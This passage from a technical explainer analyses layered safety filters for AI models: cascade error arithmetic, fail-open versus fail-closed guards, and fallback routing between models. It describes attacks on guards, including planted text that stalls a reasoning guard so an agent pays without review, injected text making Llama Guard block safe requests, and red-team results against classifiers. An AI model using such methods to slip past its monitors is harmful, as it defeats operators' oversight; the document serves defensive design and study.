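| Confirmation | 4.2% / 0.0% | 16.9% / 0.0% | 44–63 ms |
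| Screening | 20.6% / 3.6% | 23.4% / 1.1% | 202–203 ms |

Neither combination caught as many harmful inputs as the probe did alone. Across both models in the study, confirmation reduced the false-positive rate to between 0.0% and 1.1%. Screening sent 90.2 to 93.4% of inputs to the slow second filter.

The weakness of the safety pass on this model partly explains the result. At fixed thresholds, confirmation can never catch more than the weaker filter catches alone, so requiring a poor filter's agreement discards most of what a better one finds. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to confirmation, which used at most 1.1 of the 5 percentage points available, so looser thresholds might have recovered some of the missed inputs. Because even the best filter in the table missed about six harmful inputs in ten, these figures are a poor guide to how two strong text guards would perform.

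### When both filters make the same mistake

The formulas assume that the second filter is no more likely to block a legitimate request when the first has already blocked it. This is rarely true, because the words that trigger the first filter, such as "toxic gas" in a harmless question, can also trigger the second.

Noumi and colleagues represent this with a mixing parameter, ρ. On inputs that the first stage got wrong, the second stage copies the first a share ρ of the time and judges independently otherwise. In confirmation, the second filter then blocks a wrongly blocked request again with probability

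ρ + (1 − ρ)*f*₂.

If the second filter repeats the first guard's mistake half the time (ρ = 0.5) and otherwise wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, it blocks 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%, of the legitimate requests the first guard blocked. About 10,490 of those 19,980 requests stay blocked, compared with 999 if the two filters' errors were independent. A ρ of 0.1 leaves about 2,900 blocked, nearly three times as many as under independence. At a ρ of 1, the second filter frees no legitimate requests.

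Testing each filter separately doesn't reveal this problem, because the second filter could wrongly block 5% of all legitimate traffic whether or not its mistakes coincide with the first guard's. With both filters' overall error rates held at the example's values, the number of legitimate requests that stay blocked in confirmation could be anywhere from 0 to 19,980, while the number of harmful requests allowed could only range from 100 to 150. An operator who assumes the filters' errors are independent therefore risks misestimating missed attacks slightly and blocked legitimate requests by a very large amount. To find the true figure, the operator has to run the second filter on legitimate requests that the first guard blocked.

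The overlap between the two filters' mistakes can determine whether confirmation is worthwhile. The illustrative losses used earlier for the blocking threshold were 10 for each wrong refusal and 1,000 for each harmful request that the strong model answers. If the mistakes are independent, the second filter prevents 18,981 wrong refusals, which reduces losses by about 190,000, but it lets through 95 more harmful requests, which adds 95,000. If it repeats half of the first guard's wrong blocks, the reduction falls to about 95,000 and only offsets the added loss.

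The second filter has to differ from the first in its evidence, model family or method to reduce the overlap. Noumi and colleagues recommend using a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check on a property that the first model can't fake. They regard two prompts to the same model as a single detector that takes longer to run.

Different evidence would probably help most in the case of the purchasing clerk who asked about gas detection tubes. A second copy of the guard, given only the same message, is likely to block it again. The earlier conversation, and the fact that the request came from a procurement tool, could show a different filter that the block was a mistake.

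*Constitutional Classifiers++* supports choosing a second filter that uses different evidence from the first. Anthropic's researchers compared a probe on the guarded model's internal activations with two external classifiers, which are separate models that read the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the larger external classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller one's. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. Pairing the two external classifiers took more compute and gave only a modest gain.

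Choosing a second filter from a different model family also helps, but its errors still won't be independent of the first filter's. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a classical classifier that uses word frequencies with Mamba-130M, a small neural network. Only 23% of the two models' errors overlapped, and the paper described the failures as disjoint. But each model got only about 4% of the prompts wrong, so independent errors would have overlapped by about 2%. If the 23% is a share of all prompts that at least one model misclassified, the neural network repeated roughly 40% of the classical model's errors. At that rate, about 8,000 legitimate requests in the example would stay blocked.

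### What an attacker has to get past

Under confirmation, the second filter checks only the requests that the first guard blocks, and it can release them. An attacker therefore needs to get a request past only one of the two. Under screening, the request has to pass both.

With the example's rates and independent mistakes, a harmful request has a 5% chance of passing the first guard alone, 14.5% under confirmation and 0.5% under screening. If attempts were also independent of each other, an attacker would need on average about 20 attempts against the first guard, 7 against confirmation and 200 against screening. Real attackers probably need fewer, because they learn from failed attempts and reuse what works. Under confirmation, someone who can reliably fool the second filter can ignore the first.

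This conflicts with the advice to make the filters different. Differences help legitimate users because a request that one filter wrongly flags may pass the other. But under confirmation, an attacker can exploit the weaknesses of either filter, and two very different filters have more weaknesses between them than two similar ones. Under screening, differences help the operator because the attacker needs a prompt that gets past both.

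A confirming filter must therefore resist deliberate attack, and its average detection rate on ordinary traffic doesn't show that it will. Noumi and colleagues point out that the text under review can contain instructions for the judge, and they recommend passing it to the judge as clearly delimited data.

### Rechecking only the uncertain inputs

Confirmation rechecks every block, including those where the first filter was almost certain. An uncertainty band sends only the doubtful inputs to the second filter, from both sides of the threshold. If the first filter gives each input a score *s* between 0 and 1 and its threshold is 0.5, the operator chooses a margin δ and applies three rules:

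- block the input if *s* is above 0.5 + δ;
- allow it if *s* is below 0.5 − δ;
- otherwise, let the second filter decide.

If the first filter confidently blocks a share *H* of harmful inputs and *F* of legitimate ones, and a share *u* of harmful inputs and *v* of legitimate ones fall inside the band, the pair catches *H* + *uc*₂ of harmful inputs and wrongly blocks *F* + *vf*₂ of legitimate ones. Here *c*₂ and *f*₂ are now the shares of harmful and legitimate inputs inside the band that the second filter blocks. If a share *p* of all inputs is harmful, the second filter checks *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* of all traffic.

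Unlike confirmation or screening at fixed thresholds, a band can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that, in the million-request example, the first guard confidently blocks 850 harmful and 4,980 legitimate requests and confidently allows 20 harmful ones. The band contains the other 130 harmful requests and 40,000 legitimate ones. If the second filter still catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones within the band, the service allows 33 harmful requests instead of 50 and wrongly blocks 6,980 legitimate ones instead of 19,980. This takes 40,130 extra checks. No second filter can correct the first guard's confident errors on 20 harmful and 4,980 legitimate requests.

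#### GuardChain

Majhi and colleagues built GuardChain, a pipeline meant to save expensive graphics processors (GPUs) for difficult prompts. Pattern-matching rules check each prompt first. Prompts that the rules don't settle go to LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). If LightGBM's score falls within 0.15 of the 0.5 threshold, Mamba-130M, running on a GPU, classifies the prompt.

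Only 1.9% of the 5,924 test prompts, which came from the same sources as the training data, reached the GPU. But the full pipeline was less accurate than LightGBM alone, with an F1 score of 0.911 against 0.968. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. The pattern-matching rules probably caused most of the loss, because placing them in front of LightGBM had already lowered its score to 0.909. The rules settled about 18% of prompts, and no later stage could correct their mistakes.

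The uncertainty band failed on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained the filters on attacks from four sources and tested them on attacks from five others, LightGBM confidently labeled 72.2% of the attacks harmless. A classifier based on word frequencies gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so unfamiliar wording did little to lower LightGBM's confidence. The pipeline's F1 score was 0.573, compared with 0.981 for Mamba-130M when it checked every input. Widening the band did help, as the pipeline had scored only 0.478 with a margin of 0.05.

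Mamba-130M's high score is hard to interpret because 97% of that test set was attacks. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.985. The published accuracy and detection rates imply that Mamba-130M wrongly flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. The test is good evidence that LightGBM made errors with high confidence, but it doesn't show that sending every prompt to Mamba-130M would have been acceptable to users.

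Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, found related failures in image classifiers, where a small model passes uncertain images to a larger one. As they gradually degraded the images in one test, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80 and 85%. The small model should have passed on more images, but the share it passed on fell from about 50% to between 34 and 39%. In another test, with severe noise, both models' accuracy dropped to around 10%, so passing images on no longer helped. These were not safety filters, but the result suggests that a falling escalation rate does not always mean inputs have become easier.

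#### COGNIT-Guard

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) sends uncertain cases to a second filter to reduce false positives on Chinese legal and compliance questions, such as when a user quotes a criminal law article about extremist slogans to ask whether it applies. A filter running on a CPU checks each prompt first. If it puts the probability of a violation between 30% and 70%, a larger model on a specialised AI chip decides.

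In a live test on 130 prompts, the CPU filter classified 123 on its own and escalated seven. The system got 129 right (99.23%) and blocked none of the 48 harmless prompts. The CPU filter alone scored 96.92%, or 126 correct, so the seven escalations fixed three mistakes.

Zero wrong blocks out of 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and Chen's larger test suggests that the true rate wasn't zero. On 635 prompts, of which 238 were harmless, results at different confidence thresholds were:

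| Escalate when confidence is below | Share escalated | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (CPU filter only) | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% |
| 70% | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% |
| 80% | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0.00% |
| 90% | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0.00% |
| 100% (larger model only) | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% |

Escalation didn't reduce the false-positive rate at the 70% threshold that Chen used in the live system. Removing the mistaken blocks in this test required a threshold of 80% and four times as many escalations.

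The cascade was also slower than the larger model alone, averaging 41.63 milliseconds against 21.77, because the CPU filter took 38.91 milliseconds on every prompt. GuardChain was also slower on familiar attacks, taking about 33 milliseconds compared with 24 for its GPU model. Neither design answers the user faster than the larger filter would, but both leave expensive hardware free for other work.

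Escalating inputs to the larger model could do little for COGNIT-Guard's accuracy outside its specialist field. On 2,100 general safety questions, the CPU filter was right 53% of the time. The larger model was right 57% of the time after training only on compliance questions, and 65% after Chen added general examples to its training. Two-thirds of the questions were safe, so a filter that allowed everything would have been right 67% of the time.

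### Anthropic's production cascade

Of these cascades, Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the strongest published evidence, because the company measured it on real traffic and paid people to attack it. The system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The 2025 system in *Constitutional Classifiers* used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Attackers got around it by having the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier couldn't detect the code because it processed the answer without the request that set up the code. Anthropic therefore trained an "exchange classifier", which processes the answer together with the request, but this needed 50% more computing power than the earlier pair.

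To reduce compute, Anthropic first put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one. The small classifier checked all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the larger one. It still accounted for about 77% of the classifiers' compute, because it used a third as much per input but ran on ten times as many inputs. In the final design, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. The probe reuses activations that Claude computes anyway, so it adds almost no compute.

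*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four systems as follows. The third column counts serious weaknesses found by red-teamers, the people Anthropic recruited to attack the safeguards.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
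| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In December 2025, the final system ran as a shadow deployment, meaning it processed real traffic but its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check. Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000, of which the system would have refused about 500. If Anthropic had refused every request the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

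Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag only triggers another check. An operator can therefore set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all known attacks. The second stage's detection rate then limits the whole system's, so it needs to be very high. In the million-request example, suppose the operator lowers the first guard's threshold until it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 10% of legitimate ones. With the same second filter, requiring confirmation still lets through 109 harmful requests. Even if the first guard caught every harmful request, 100 would get through because the second filter misses 10%.

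Anthropic also departs from strict confirmation in how it reaches the final verdict. For escalated exchanges, it combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These scores are logits, which are positive when a filter rates harm as more likely than not and rise with the estimated probability. Suppose the probe gives +4, the classifier gives −2 and the system blocks anything above zero. Strict confirmation would release the exchange because the classifier didn't flag it. The weighted score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the exchange stays blocked. When the probe's score is high, an attacker therefore has to get the classifier's score well below its threshold. But if the attacker keeps the probe's score low enough, the classifier never runs on the exchange.

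Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which Anthropic defines as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. Red-teamers had found five in 569,000 attempts on the version with the small classifier. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two, so the difference is too small to show that the final system is harder to break. But the results suggest that Anthropic cut the computation by a factor of eight without making the system much easier to break.

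No red-teamer found a single method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Paid red-teamers had not found such a method against the small-classifier version either, but experts outside that programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

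## When the guard gives no verdict or is attacked

A guard that crashes, times out or hits a rate limit gives no verdict for a second filter to correct. The service must then either fail open, letting the input through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it. Attackers complicate this choice because some can make a guard stall and others can make it block legitimate users.

### What services do by default

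Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which sits between a company's applications and the models they use, checks messages with Llama Guard 3 8B, running on Cloudflare's own computing service. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, as of November 2025 the gateway failed closed, meaning it blocked the request when the guard model did not respond, if the operator had set at least one category of harmful content to "block".

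Algolia, a search company whose Agent Studio lets customers build chat agents, designed the guard to fail open so that a guard outage would not disrupt those agents. When the guard's model times out, returns an error or reaches a rate limit, the message goes through. The product's test area displays an error when this happens, but no error appears in production. Algolia lists an expired access key and a wrong model name among the common causes. Both persist until somebody fixes them, so an agent could run unguarded for weeks while appearing to work normally.

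Azure's filter also fails open, but Microsoft advises developers to check each response for the error marker that shows the filter didn't run. An application that does so can withhold any unfiltered answer, so that the service as a whole fails closed. The application has to check before it displays the answer or, in an agent, before it carries out the model's proposed action.

Databricks stops a request when the guard times out. A company that moves an application from Databricks to Azure could switch from fail-closed to fail-open without anyone deciding to.

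### What an outage costs

Suppose the guard and the model each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. In a 30-day month, the model is down for about 43 minutes. A fail-closed service works only when both components work, which is about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), so it is down for about 86 minutes. A fail-open service is down for about 43 minutes, but about 1,000 requests in every million arrive while the guard is down and go unchecked.

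A backup guard, which runs only when the first one gives no verdict, reduces the harm from either rule. If the backup works 99% of the time and fails independently, it checks about 990 of those 1,000 requests and leaves about 10 without a verdict.

| Rule when no guard answers | Downtime per month | Unchecked requests per million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fail-closed, no backup | 86 minutes | 0 |
| Fail-open, no backup | 43 minutes | about 1,000 |
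| Fail-closed, with backup | 44 minutes | 0 |
| Fail-open, with backup | 43 minutes | about 10 |

Failing closed reduces availability more when a request needs several verdicts. If every request needs verdicts from three guards running in parallel, and each guard is up 99.9% of the time and fails independently, a fail-closed service would be down for about 2.2 hours a month. An agent may need a separate verdict for every action. If each guard call fails independently one time in a thousand, a job with 20 actions has about a 2% chance of missing at least one verdict.

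Time limits can cause far more missing verdicts than outages do. Uber's target is for 90% of guard calls to finish in under 100 milliseconds. An operator that only just met that target and cut off every slower call would get no verdict on 10% of its calls.

To choose between the rules, the operator can compare the harm from unchecked requests with the harm from stopped ones. During an outage, the best estimate of *p* is the harmful share of ordinary traffic. With the same losses *L* and *c* as in the blocking threshold, stopping unchecked requests is cheaper when

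*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

In the running example, one request in a thousand is harmful, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 10. Letting 1,000 unchecked requests through has an expected loss of 1,000, while stopping them has an expected loss of 9,990. Failing open adds about one harmful request to the 50 that the guard misses when it is working. Failing closed has the lower expected loss only if *L* is above 9,990, as it would be for a service that could help someone build a biological weapon.

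This calculation assumes that harmful requests are no more common among unchecked requests than in overall traffic. Attackers who can cause timeouts break that assumption. If they add nine harmful requests that make the guard time out, 10 of the 1,009 unchecked requests are harmful. Letting them all through then costs 10,000, slightly more than stopping them all.

A service can treat a general outage differently from an isolated timeout. When the guard is down for all requests, a missing verdict is no evidence about any particular input. A timeout on one input while the guard is answering other requests is a reason for suspicion. But a long, harmless document can also cause a timeout, so the service should offer that user another route, such as a shorter input or a slower check.

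### When failures coincide

The figure of 10 unchecked requests holds only if the two guards fail independently. Guards that share a cloud region, a provider account or an access key can go down together. If one in ten of the first guard's outages also takes out the backup, those shared outages leave 100 of the 1,000 requests unchecked. The backup also fails to check 1% of the other 900, which brings the total to 109, about eleven times as many as if the guards failed independently.

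Algolia lets customers use the same provider for the guard and the agent's model. If the whole provider goes down, unchecked messages get through the guard but reach a model that isn't running. A rate limit on the guard's model alone is more dangerous, because the agent's model continues to answer unchecked messages.

Some routers let operators set up backup guards. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes a chain in which the operator specifies what happens after each guard passes or fails an input. The next step can be a different guard or the same guard again. Retrying the same guard helps with a brief network fault but does little during a long outage.

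LiteLLM's documented settings provide one action for "pass" and one for "fail". Its test tool reports errors separately, but the settings list no separate action for them, so a block and a technical error appear to follow the same rule. If so, a guard meant as a backup for outages would also recheck every input that the first guard blocked. It would then act as a confirming filter, which in the earlier example released 95 of the 950 harmful requests that the first guard had caught.

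Retrying the same guard has a similar side effect. If the guard misses 5% of harmful requests and its verdict varies randomly between runs, two runs let through up to 9.75%. Operators need to check that the backup runs only after an error. If their router can't distinguish an error from a block, they can handle errors in their own code before the chain continues.

### Making the guard block legitimate users

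Much of the research on attacking guards concerns harmful requests that get through, but *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first posted in 2024) studies attacks that make guards block safe requests. The attacker adds text to another person's requests, for instance by tampering with a template stored in that person's software. When the attacker also had a copy of the guard, short and seemingly harmless additions made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of the test requests, which included general questions, mathematics and programming.

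An attacker can easily get a copy of this guard, because Meta publishes it. Cloudflare's gateway uses the same model, although Zhang and colleagues tested only the model, not Cloudflare's service. Getting access to the victim's requests is harder. An attacker who can alter the victim's software could also disrupt it more directly, for example by shutting it down, but Zhang and colleagues argue that causing false positives is stealthier.

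Neither fail-open nor fail-closed helps here, because the guard does return a verdict. The victim loses almost all access if the service refuses blocked requests, but gets answers from a weaker model if it redirects them. A second filter could restore the original model's answers, provided the added text doesn't trigger that filter too. If it wrongly blocked 5% of the affected requests, the share that stayed blocked would fall from 97% to about 5%. The attack would still send many more requests than usual down the second path, which could overload it.

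Penalties on whole accounts could make false positives much more damaging. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to its cyber models when suspicious activity in the customer's traffic exceeds certain thresholds. If the customer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may limit the suspension to one person, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organization may lose access. An attacker who could trigger the checks through one employee's requests might cut off everyone else. OpenAI has not reported such an attack, but the possibility is a good reason to supply the identifiers.

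Agents give attackers an easier way to insert text, because they read web pages and files written by strangers. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in files that a coding agent would read. With clean files, the agent's safety check rated no action as high-risk. With the planted text, it rated legitimate actions as medium- or high-risk, and a strict service would have blocked them. The researchers had designed the attack to slow the check down, and these false positives were a side effect.

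### Stalling a reasoning guard

A reasoning guard is a language model that writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. Such guards suit agents because the safety of an action can depend on the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and what it has read. But a longer analysis takes more time and computing power, and the agent can't safely act until the guard finishes.

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that planted text could greatly lengthen the guard's analysis. The same texts worked unchanged on eight other models, including models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and made them write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In a multi-agent system, one guard call took more than 12 minutes. Because the attack carries over between model families, a backup guard from another developer may fail along with the first.

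The researchers also tested different timeout rules. They built a shopping site and gave an agent 10 tasks, such as searching for products and checking out. A reasoning guard reviewed each action. In two of the four conditions, if the guard didn't answer within 30 seconds, the service allowed or blocked the action by default.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average guard time per step |
|---|---:|---:|
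| Clean site | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds |
| Attack, timeout means allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds |
| Attack, timeout means block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds |

When the service treated a timeout as "allow", the agent completed one more task than it had on the clean site. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to timeouts letting the agent past the guard, which sometimes blocked legitimate actions while under attack. During checkout, the guard timed out on 10 of 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and submitted the payment without review. When the service treated a timeout as "block", it stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

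Ten tasks are too few to measure how either rule affects success, and differences of one to three tasks could easily be chance. The agent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, and failed half the tasks even on the clean site. The average time of 57.5 seconds is also hard to reconcile with a 30-second limit unless it includes something besides the guard call. The test does show that planted text can cause timeouts and that the default rule then determines what the agent may do.

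The payment was part of the task, so the test doesn't show that an attacker stole money. To steal money, the attacker would also have to persuade the agent to pay the wrong person. A guard might normally stop such a payment, but the fail-open rule removes that protection when an attacker is most likely to be active.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either timeout rule. This is fair if any damage counts as a win, but the amount of damage depends on the rule and the task. A blocked checkout loses the shop a sale and delays the customer, while an unreviewed payment to a criminal could cost much more. For a product search, failing open may be the better choice.

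#### Limits that don't solve the problem

An operator can cap the length of the guard's analysis instead of its running time. This limits computation, but the guard can still reach the cap before giving a verdict. In the multi-agent test, the guard reached its cap and then passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. In a test with a desktop agent, the software treated a cut-off answer as "unsafe" and stopped legitimate actions.

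The code that reads the guard's answer can therefore determine whether the service fails open or closed. The service fails open if the code treats a missing danger rating as approval, and closed if it requires an explicit "safe". Operators can check which rule they have by giving the code an empty answer and one that stops halfway.

A more capable guard doesn't necessarily help. Zhou and colleagues report that models with stronger reasoning produced longer analyses because they followed the planted text more faithfully. But in their shopping test, the attack made GPT-4o-mini almost 28 times slower and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only about 7 times slower, so reasoning ability alone doesn't predict how badly a guard will stall. An ordinary detector for planted instructions also missed the texts, rating them almost certainly harmless.

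One poisoned input can also delay other users. In a test where several agents shared one guard, a single stalled request made the other agents wait between 113 and 146 seconds and reduced throughput by 23%. This weakens any rule that fails closed on isolated timeouts but open during outages, because an attacker can cause a slowdown that looks like an ordinary outage, and their next harmful request may arrive during it. Separate capacity for each customer or agent would limit how far the delays spread.

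### A backup check with a fixed cost

A backup guard resists stalling better if it can't write a long analysis. A small classifier that returns only a score does about the same amount of work on any input of a given length, so capping input length puts a firm limit on its running time. The classifier can also run on the operator's own processors, where an outage or rate limit at the main guard's provider won't affect it.

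Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that training a guard to answer briefly makes it harder for planted text to lengthen its output. The desktop agent's guard had learned to give a brief analysis followed by "safe" or "unsafe". To make it write 18 times as much, the researchers also had to force it to continue past its usual stopping point. An attacker who controls only a web page may be unable to do this, because it requires interfering with how the guard's software generates text. Operators can reduce the risk of overlong output by enforcing the length limit outside the guard model.

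The backup's accuracy matters more than its average share of traffic suggests. In an ordinary outage, it checks about one request in a thousand, so a mediocre filter does little harm. But an attacker who can stall the main guard at will can send every harmful request to the backup. If the main guard misses 5% of attacks and the backup misses 72%, as GuardChain's lightweight decision-tree filter did with unfamiliar ones, stalling the guard makes an attack about fourteen times as likely to get through, even though the system still checks every request.

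An operator can set a stricter threshold for the backup after an isolated timeout than during a general outage. The backup will then wrongly block more of the legitimate inputs that time out, but few legitimate inputs should time out unless the time limit is too short. An attacker could also still carry out the false-positive attack by planting text that makes the backup block everything.

If the backup gives no verdict either, the service can treat the missing verdict like a block and send the input to a less capable model. With the earlier illustrative values and a fallback that removes 90% of the harm, the total loss for the 1,000 unchecked requests is 2,098, compared with 1,000 for allowing them and 9,990 for refusing them. Two more harmful requests that stall the guard would be enough to give redirection the lowest loss of the three. But the fallback model has to be safe without the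 missing guard, and a long outage would send it all of the service's traffic.

### Different rules for different actions

A service can set different timeout rules for different agent actions. If the guard stalls, the service can let a product search proceed but stop and ask the user before a payment. In the shopping test, this rule would have prevented the unreviewed payment and allowed any of the 34 stopped actions that were searches or page views.

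For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions through its API, OpenAI recommends that developers compare every proposed tool call with the agreed scope of the work before running it. The developer's system should deny unauthorized actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to approve, and "fail closed when review is unavailable". OpenAI also recommends limits on file and network access that work independently of the review. For example, an agent that can reach only the client's test servers still can't reach anyone else's if the guard stalls.

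Ordinary program code should assign actions to risk classes, because planted text may cause a language model to classify a payment as a search. The class should also depend on what the action affects, since deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database may use the same command.

An attacker can still combine actions that look harmless separately. Reading a customer record and opening a web page may each be low-risk, but an agent that puts the record into the page's address sends it to the page's owner. A rule that allows both actions during a timeout would not prevent this. Independent network limits that allow only approved addresses would stop the transfer.

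The rule also leaves the most valuable actions open to denial of service. An attacker who stalls the guard on a checkout page can stop every payment there, even though no unreviewed payment gets through. Human approval restores some service, but at two minutes each, the 34 stopped actions from the shopping test would take a reviewer over an hour, and an attacker can easily produce more. Reviewers under that pressure may also start approving actions without reading them.

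### Approving a few safe actions in advance

For a machine that moves, stopping every action can also be dangerous. A robot arm that freezes while gripping someone needs to release its grip, even if its guard has crashed. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose giving robots a small set of emergency actions that remain available when the normal authorization check is unavailable. Their examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

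AuthGuard-R checks whether the operator has authorized what a robot is about to do. The operator signs a digital description of the task that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. A language model can propose how to carry out the task, but ordinary program code compares each proposal with the signed description. Suppose a hospital robot has permission to take medicine to Station 101 and reads a sign telling it to deliver to Station 103. The code rejects the new destination, even if the route there is physically safe, because it doesn't match the signed description. A separate check decides whether an authorized action is physically safe.

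For normal actions, AuthGuard-R fails closed. It rejects an action if the signature is invalid, the task has expired, information is missing or the checking code crashes. Emergency actions have their own policy, with narrow conditions for each. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against letting the robot's controller carry out the language model's raw proposal when the authorization program crashes, since the system would then fail open by accident.

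The check mostly compares names and numbers with permitted values, so planted text can't prolong it the way it can prolong a language model's reasoning. An attacker can still send a flood of requests, cut the power or block the network. Chepuri and Srivastava state that their security proofs don't cover these attacks.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attack trials with two language models as planners. The planners followed the attacker's instructions in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorized actions. This is good evidence that the code enforced the written policy on those attacks, but weaker evidence about availability. In a separate test, the system accepted all seven legitimate actions, but seven are too few to rule out that it wrongly rejects up to about a third of such actions. They report no test of the emergency actions or of attacks that use repeated false warnings.

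False warnings are the main attack that an emergency set leaves open. If a fake sign can trigger the robot's fire response, an attacker can repeatedly make it stop or return to base. Each action is physically safe, but the medicine never arrives. Stopping may also be unsafe in some places, such as a busy road or a doorway that people need to get through, so designers have to decide which actions are safe in each situation.

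Early in the experiments, the signed policy mistakenly left out the condition that the robot return to base only when its battery was low. AuthGuard-R accepted an unwarranted return because the policy allowed it, and rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition. Emergency actions need a condition like this, based on a reading that an attacker can't change by putting text in front of the camera.

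## Sizing and running the fallback path

Redirecting a blocked input restores service only if the fallback model has the capacity to answer it. Anthropic's interface is a useful example because the company has documented how a redirected request normally proceeds and what happens when the fallback model is at capacity.

### One redirected request

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5 to debug some network code, and the cybersecurity classifier flags the request by mistake. If the application's developer hasn't turned on fallback, Anthropic returns a response with the success code 200, the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". The response also contains an explanation for the user, but Anthropic may change its wording, so the application should use the stop reason to detect the refusal.

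If fallback is on, Anthropic runs the same request on Opus 4.8. Developers can also choose their own fallback models, but for Fable 5 Anthropic permits only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to its *Fallback credit*. The request must be valid for every model on the developer's list. If it uses a feature that one of them lacks, Anthropic usually rejects it at the start, so adding a fallback can make a request fail that would have worked on Fable 5 alone.

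The response names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. It opens with a marker that records which model declined, which took over, and the category of the block. A separate usage record lists every attempt. The user waits a little longer than usual because Opus 4.8 can't start until the classifier has stopped Fable 5.

The programmer's next message goes straight to Opus 4.8, even if it has nothing to do with security. This sticky routing avoids a second block. The flagged text is still in the conversation's history, so sending it back to Fable 5 would trigger the classifier again, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic keeps the routing record for about an hour. The record contains the model's name and a hash (a short code computed from the conversation so far), but not the messages.

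Later answers from Opus 4.8 carry no marker, because no model declined those turns. An application that uses only the marker to tell users about a switch will label only the first weaker answer. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee sticky routing, so the conversation may return to Fable 5 at any time, and the application has to be ready for another refusal.

### Interrupted answers, agents and batches

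A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If the application displays text as the model writes it, the user already has the first part, and Opus 4.8 continues from there, with the marker showing where it took over. If the application waits for complete answers, Anthropic discards the unfinished text and Opus 4.8 starts again. Continuing saves work, but it leaves an attacker with whatever Fable 5 wrote before the classifier stopped it. It also lets Opus 4.8, the weaker model, build on text that it might not have been able to write itself.

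Fable 5's reasoning doesn't carry over to Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes on only the text of the unfinished answer, and it drops the reasoning stored from earlier turns because Opus 4.8 can't read it. This hardly matters in a short chat, but in a long coding job Opus 4.8 gets only the visible messages and results, and may have to work out again the reasons for Fable 5's approach.

A retry can also repeat work that tools have already done. Developers who write their own retry can often resume the partial answer, so tools that already ran on Anthropic's servers don't run again. If they start over, the tools run a second time and Anthropic charges for them again. Repeating an action such as placing an order could do more damage than repeating a search. Amazon Web Services' *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns against retrying actions with side effects unless the receiving service guarantees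 that they happen only once.

Agents often pass parts of a job to subagents, which make their own calls to a model. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls from inside a tool, so developers have to set it on each of those calls. If one subagent gets a refusal, only that subagent moves to Opus 4.8, and the others stay on Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues also warn about retry buttons and similar features that build their own requests. If the developer forgot to set the fallback there, a user who presses "retry" after a refusal will probably get another refusal.

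Anthropic's built-in fallback doesn't work for batches, which are large sets of requests that a developer submits together. Anthropic marks a refused request in a batch as "succeeded" because the processing finished. With a 2% block rate, a batch of 100,000 requests would contain 2,000 refusals marked as "succeeded". The developer has to find them by their stop reason and resubmit them to another model.

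### What a switch costs

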